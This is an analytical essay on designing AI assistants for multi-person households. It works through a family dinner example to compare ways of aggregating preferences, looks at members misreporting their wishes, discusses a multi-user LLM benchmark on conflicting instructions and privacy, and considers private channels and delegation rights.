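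### Who ends up in control

*These cameras are just like the Eye of Sauron* (2026) asked domestic workers in the UK about smart devices in their own homes as well as their employers'. One participant said their father had bought the cameras and kept sole admin permissions because he "sees himself as the head of the family". Another described a home where people relied on trust and asked for one another's consent. The workers reported much less conflict at home than at work. These accounts show that a family's hierarchy can carry over into who controls its devices, but not how often this happens.

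Technical skill can matter as much as ownership. *AI For Privacy in Smart Homes* (2025) warns that technically proficient members can dominate the privacy settings, to the disadvantage of children, older adults and people with less experience of technology. It proposes using generative AI as a neutral intermediary to simplify the settings. That would help a grandmother who can't find the right menu, but she still couldn't change anything if only her son-in-law had admin rights.

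The review by Chen and colleagues is a useful catalogue of such problems but a poor guide to how common they are. It only included studies that linked the involvement of other people to an identifiable risk, and the reviewers excluded 65 papers mainly because they lacked this link. The review is therefore unlikely to include families whose shared speaker causes no trouble.

### A hundred dinners

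Suppose a woman lives with her teenage son, and her mother eats with them three nights in five. The woman orders the ingredients through a shared assistant and cooks. Of the last 100 dinners, 60 were vegetarian. A model that treats the account as one user would calculate the log-odds of a vegetarian dinner, ln(60/40) = 0.41, and infer a mild preference for vegetarian food.

| | Vegetarian | Not vegetarian | Log-odds |
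|---|---|---|---|
| Grandmother present | 57 | 3 | +2.94 |
| Grandmother absent | 3 | 37 | −2.51 |
| All dinners | 60 | 40 | +0.41 |

Nobody in this family has the mild taste. The one-user model would do best by predicting a vegetarian dinner every night, which would be right 60 times. A model with data on whether the grandmother was there would be right 94 times.

The assistant may have no record of who was at the table. If the orders show only whether each dinner was vegetarian, and the grandmother's visits follow no pattern, engineers can't tell that there were two kinds of night, because a 60 per cent chance of a vegetarian dinner every night would produce the same data. If she came for weeks at a time, the vegetarian dinners would cluster, and a model could infer that something had changed. Her favourite tea in the same orders as the vegetarian dinners would be another clue. Even if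 the model distinguished two kinds of night, engineers couldn't conclude that it had distinguished two people, since a family that gave up meat for Lent would leave a similar pattern.

### Does she like it?

The grandmother's presence alone doesn't show why her daughter cooked vegetarian food. The 40 other dinners make it unlikely that the daughter loves such food in general, but she may enjoy her mother's recipes in her mother's company. Or she may be deferring to her mother, who complains if anyone at the table eats meat. Or she may feel she owes her mother a vegetarian meal, perhaps because she promised to respect her religion. All three explanations fit 57 dinners out of 60.

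One could ask the daughter, in private, what she would cook if her mother sincerely said she was happy to eat her own dish while the others had chicken. If the daughter would still make a vegetarian dinner for everyone, she probably likes it. If she would switch to chicken, she has been either deferring to her mother or meeting an obligation that her mother's offer would lift. To help tell which, one could also ask whether she would use chicken stock in the soup if her mother could never find out. Someone who only wanted to avoid a quarrel might, but someone who had made a promise probably wouldn't.

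Neither question is perfect. If she made the promise to her late father, her mother can't release her from it, and she would answer the first question as if she simply liked the food. She might also refuse, out of love, to deceive her mother. Her answers may also change over time. Kanwal and Tran review evidence that people often come to value an option more after choosing it, especially if their initial preference was weak. She may come to like vegetarian dinners after cooking dozens of them, even if she started out of duty.

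The differences would matter if the assistant had to book a restaurant for the daughter's birthday, with her mother as a guest. If the daughter likes vegetarian food when she is with her mother, the assistant should book a vegetarian restaurant. If she has been deferring to her mother all year, she might be very grateful for a restaurant where her mother can have a good curry and she can have a steak.

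### Four ways to build the assistant

The simplest design pools everyone's orders on the account and needs no other data. It would suggest vegetarian food on nights when the daughter and her son want chicken. It also gives the most influence to whoever orders most, so if the boy asked for snacks twenty times a day, the family's profile would soon reflect mostly his preferences.

The assistant could also learn each person's preferences separately and combine them by a rule. This requires identifying who is eating and getting scores from each of them on a common scale. Suppose these are the scores for a night when the grandmother is there. "Two dishes" means the daughter cooks one with meat and one without.

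| | Vegetarian dinner | Chicken | Two dishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grandmother | 8 | 0 | 7 |
| Daughter | 5 | 6 | 3 |
| Grandson | 4 | 9 | 8 |
| Total | 17 | 15 | 18 |
| Lowest score | 4 | 0 | 3 |

Averaging the scores selects the two-dish option. A rule that protects the worst-off person selects the vegetarian dinner, because its lowest score is the highest of the three. Designers of group recommender systems, which suggest a film or restaurant to several people at once, use both rules and call the second one "least misery". Designers can also combine the rules, for instance by ruling out any option that somebody scores below 2 and then taking the highest average, which would again select the two-dish option. Counting only favourites would select chicken, which has the lowest total and leaves the grandmother without a dinner she can eat.

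All but the last of these rules treat a 4 from a teenager as equal to a 4 from his mother. They also treat her 3 for making two dishes as a matter of taste, when it mostly reflects the work of cooking twice. This design favours people who state their wishes strongly, and would give little to a woman like the one Sen described, who barely distinguishes her own welfare from her family's.

A third design would adapt economists' collective household model and estimate how much weight each person's wishes carried in past dinners. Here the daughter's influence is easy to confuse with the grandmother's, because the vegetarian dinner can score highest whichever of them has more weight. If the weights are 25 per cent for the grandmother, 50 for the daughter and 25 for the grandson, it scores 5.5, against 5.25 for each alternative. If they are 70, 10 and 20 per cent, it scores 6.9, against 6.8 for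 two dishes and 2.4 for chicken. So the family may eat vegetarian food because the grandmother's wishes carry the most weight, or because the daughter's do and she prefers not to cook twice. The choices on the other nights would help to distinguish these explanations, but there were only three such nights.

The engineers would therefore need private ratings from each person as well as the order history. Ideally, they would also have a change that affected someone's influence but not anyone's tastes, as economists hoped child benefit would. If the grandmother started paying for the groceries and vegetarian dinners then became more common, that would be some evidence of bargaining, though her daughter might just be grateful. A model with accurate weights would predict the family's dinners well, but an assistant that used those weights to order dinner would reproduce the family's existing balance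 of power.

The fourth design would record roles and obligations. For this family, it might record that dinner is vegetarian when the grandmother comes because of her daughter's promise, and that the grandmother can waive the promise. The family would have to supply this information, since it is not in the orders. The assistant could then handle the birthday sensibly by asking the grandmother whether she minded a restaurant that also served meat. It could also handle an Ivorian farmer's yam money, which the other designs would have trouble distinguishing from his cocoa money.

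But families disagree about who owes what. Someone setting up the assistant might list cooking as the daughter's duty only because she has always done it. The design favours whoever describes the roles, often the account owner, much as men in Mount Hagen could present their own wishes as the clan's. For these dinners, combining designs would probably work best. The assistant could treat the promise as a fixed limit as long as the daughter and grandmother both confirm it, and choose among vegetarian dishes by a rule that counts everyone's preferences, including those of whoever has to cook.

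### When the grandson exaggerates

The grandson can gain by lying about his scores. If he reports a score of 0 for the vegetarian dinner, its lowest score drops from 4 to 0, and the rule that protects the worst-off person selects the two-dish option instead. His true score for that option is 8, so he does much better, while his mother's score falls from 5 to 3.

*Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) studies a robot that helps several people, or "principals". In an ordinary assistance game, the robot helps one person whose goals it has to learn, so that person has every reason to be honest. When there are several principals, each can try to steer the robot towards their own goals. The paper applies a theorem by the philosopher Allan Gibbard. Roughly, any method of choosing that doesn't involve chance gives somebody a reason to misreport their goals in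 some situations, unless one person decides or there are only two possible outcomes.

In one illustration, two simulated people each showed a robot a path across a grid of squares, and the robot combined the two demonstrations to work out what to aim for. If their tastes overlapped, the second person did best by showing the path she really liked; otherwise, she did better by showing a different one.

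Letting chance decide can remove the incentive to lie. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that nobody gains by misreporting their preferences under a "random dictatorship", in which the system picks a person at random and does what that person wants. This would still serve the grandmother poorly, because the other two family members like chicken best and the family would have it on about two of every three nights when she came.

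A second paper from 2020, *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* by Fickinger, Critch and colleagues, proposes learning people's preferences from choices that have real consequences for them. In the paper's example, three voters choose among three options by plurality. When a vote affects only the final decision, a voter has a reason to mislead in a third of the possible sets of preferences. When voters also receive the option they vote for, and care about that as much as about the decision, the proportion falls to a ninth.

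A family could try this by taking turns to order for the whole table before the assistant took over. A boy who claims in a questionnaire to hate vegetables loses nothing, but if he keeps up the pretence when he orders, he misses the vegetable lasagne he secretly likes. However, an order doesn't show why someone chose the dish, even when they have to live with the result. When it is the daughter's turn, she may order a vegetarian dinner because her mother is sitting opposite her. She isn't trying to mislead anyone, but a system that treated each order as the person's own taste would misread her.

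### Learned weights and chosen weights

An engineer might estimate that the grandmother's wishes carry 70 per cent of the weight in the family's decisions, and then program the assistant to give them that weight. The estimate is a claim about the family that more data could show to be wrong, but programming the assistant to follow it is a decision about how to treat people, which no amount of data about the family's past can justify alone. Because the same number can appear in both, the engineer may not notice making that decision.

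The second step can also make the first look more accurate than it is. While the daughter orders dinner herself, her son can argue with her each evening and sometimes win. If the assistant starts ordering automatically with the estimated weights, they may not argue at all. Its own orders then enter the history, so the next estimate will appear to confirm the weights. Even if the family had been about to change, the data would no longer show it.

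Kanwal and Tran point to feminist and critical race scholars who reject taking existing preferences, such as those about care and obedience, at face value where people are unequal. The same objection applies even more strongly to existing influence. If a father's wishes have always prevailed because everyone fears his temper, a model will estimate a high weight for him, and an assistant that used that weight would be enforcing his wishes.

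A defender of learned weights could answer that a company shouldn't change who has influence in a family. Equal weights aren't neutral either, since they might let two teenagers overrule their mother about bedtime, which few families would want. But using the estimated weights is also a choice by the company, so it can't avoid responsibility by pointing to the data. It seems more reasonable to use estimates of influence to predict what a family will do, and to let its members set the weights openly, with a limit on how badly any of them can fare, which matters most in families where an open discussion would go badly.

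### Several people in one message

Today's language models would struggle to apply agreed weights reliably. Yang, Zhu and colleagues explain in *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (2026) that the usual chat format has a single "user" role. When several people talk to an assistant, the system typically has to combine their messages into one, with the sender's name before each.

They tested 26 models on three invented workplace tasks: following conflicting instructions from people of different rank, guarding confidential information, and arranging a meeting. GLM-5.3, the best model at arranging meetings, succeeded about 80 per cent of the time. Conflict between users made most models worse at carrying out instructions. GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy fell from 94 to 87 per cent.

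Protecting private information also became harder as conversations went on. Claude Sonnet 5's privacy score dropped from 99.7 in the first round to 91.1 by the tenth. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 99.9 on privacy but only 60.4 on helping people who were entitled to the information. Such an assistant might keep the grandmother's medical appointments secret from her son but also fail to tell her when they are.

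In a company, a chief executive's instructions override an engineer's, so Yang and colleagues could mark answers as right or wrong. Families seldom have such clear ranks, and when someone claims to be the head, as the father with the cameras did, others may dispute it. Yang and colleagues write that their fixed hierarchy is "not a recommendation". Their general model uses weights set outside it, and they leave combining people's varied preferences to future work.

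### Private channels, refusal and delegation

With a private channel, the grandmother could tell the assistant that she would gladly eat a cheese sandwich to save her daughter from cooking twice, but that her daughter would be hurt to hear it. The assistant could then suggest a cold supper without giving the reason. The channel is private only if the account owner can't read the conversation history and the model doesn't disclose it. Because the models in the tests leaked more over time, Yang and colleagues recommend access checks outside the model as well as written instructions.

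Even when a channel is secure, family members can infer what someone said in private from what the assistant does next. If chicken disappears from the menu the day after the grandmother talks to the assistant, the grandson will guess why. Secrecy also makes coordination harder. GLM-5.3 arranged 85 per cent of meetings successfully when participants disclosed all their constraints, but 75 per cent when they disclosed only some. For most dinners a family would do better to talk openly, but the private channel should be available when someone can't.

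A right to refuse being spoken for would deal with remarks such as a grandson's "Gran's fine with chicken". One problem listed in Chen and colleagues' review is that assistants treat a third party's speech as the primary user's own. The reverse mistake would be to store the grandson's remark as his grandmother's preference. The assistant should record it as something he said about her and check with her before acting on it. If she does not want to use the assistant at all, it should leave her preference blank and let her family ask her in person. The nanny should also be able to have her name deleted without asking her employer for the password.

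Some people will want others to speak for them, as Mrs Kim wanted her children to make her medical decisions. The grandmother could let her daughter choose her meals but not her medicines, under an arrangement that would lapse after a month unless she renewed it. She also needs to be able to end it without her daughter's approval, which would be difficult in a system where her daughter, as the admin, can remove her from the home.

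Companies could fix this by letting any adult in a household withdraw a delegation or delete her own data, whatever the owner's settings. They would have to verify who was asking, perhaps by phone, because someone could imitate her voice. Telling the owner about a withdrawn delegation could start the quarrel she was trying to avoid, so she should be able to choose whether the owner is notified. The assistant could simply start asking the grandmother about dinner again, though she would have to explain why herself if her daughter noticed and asked.
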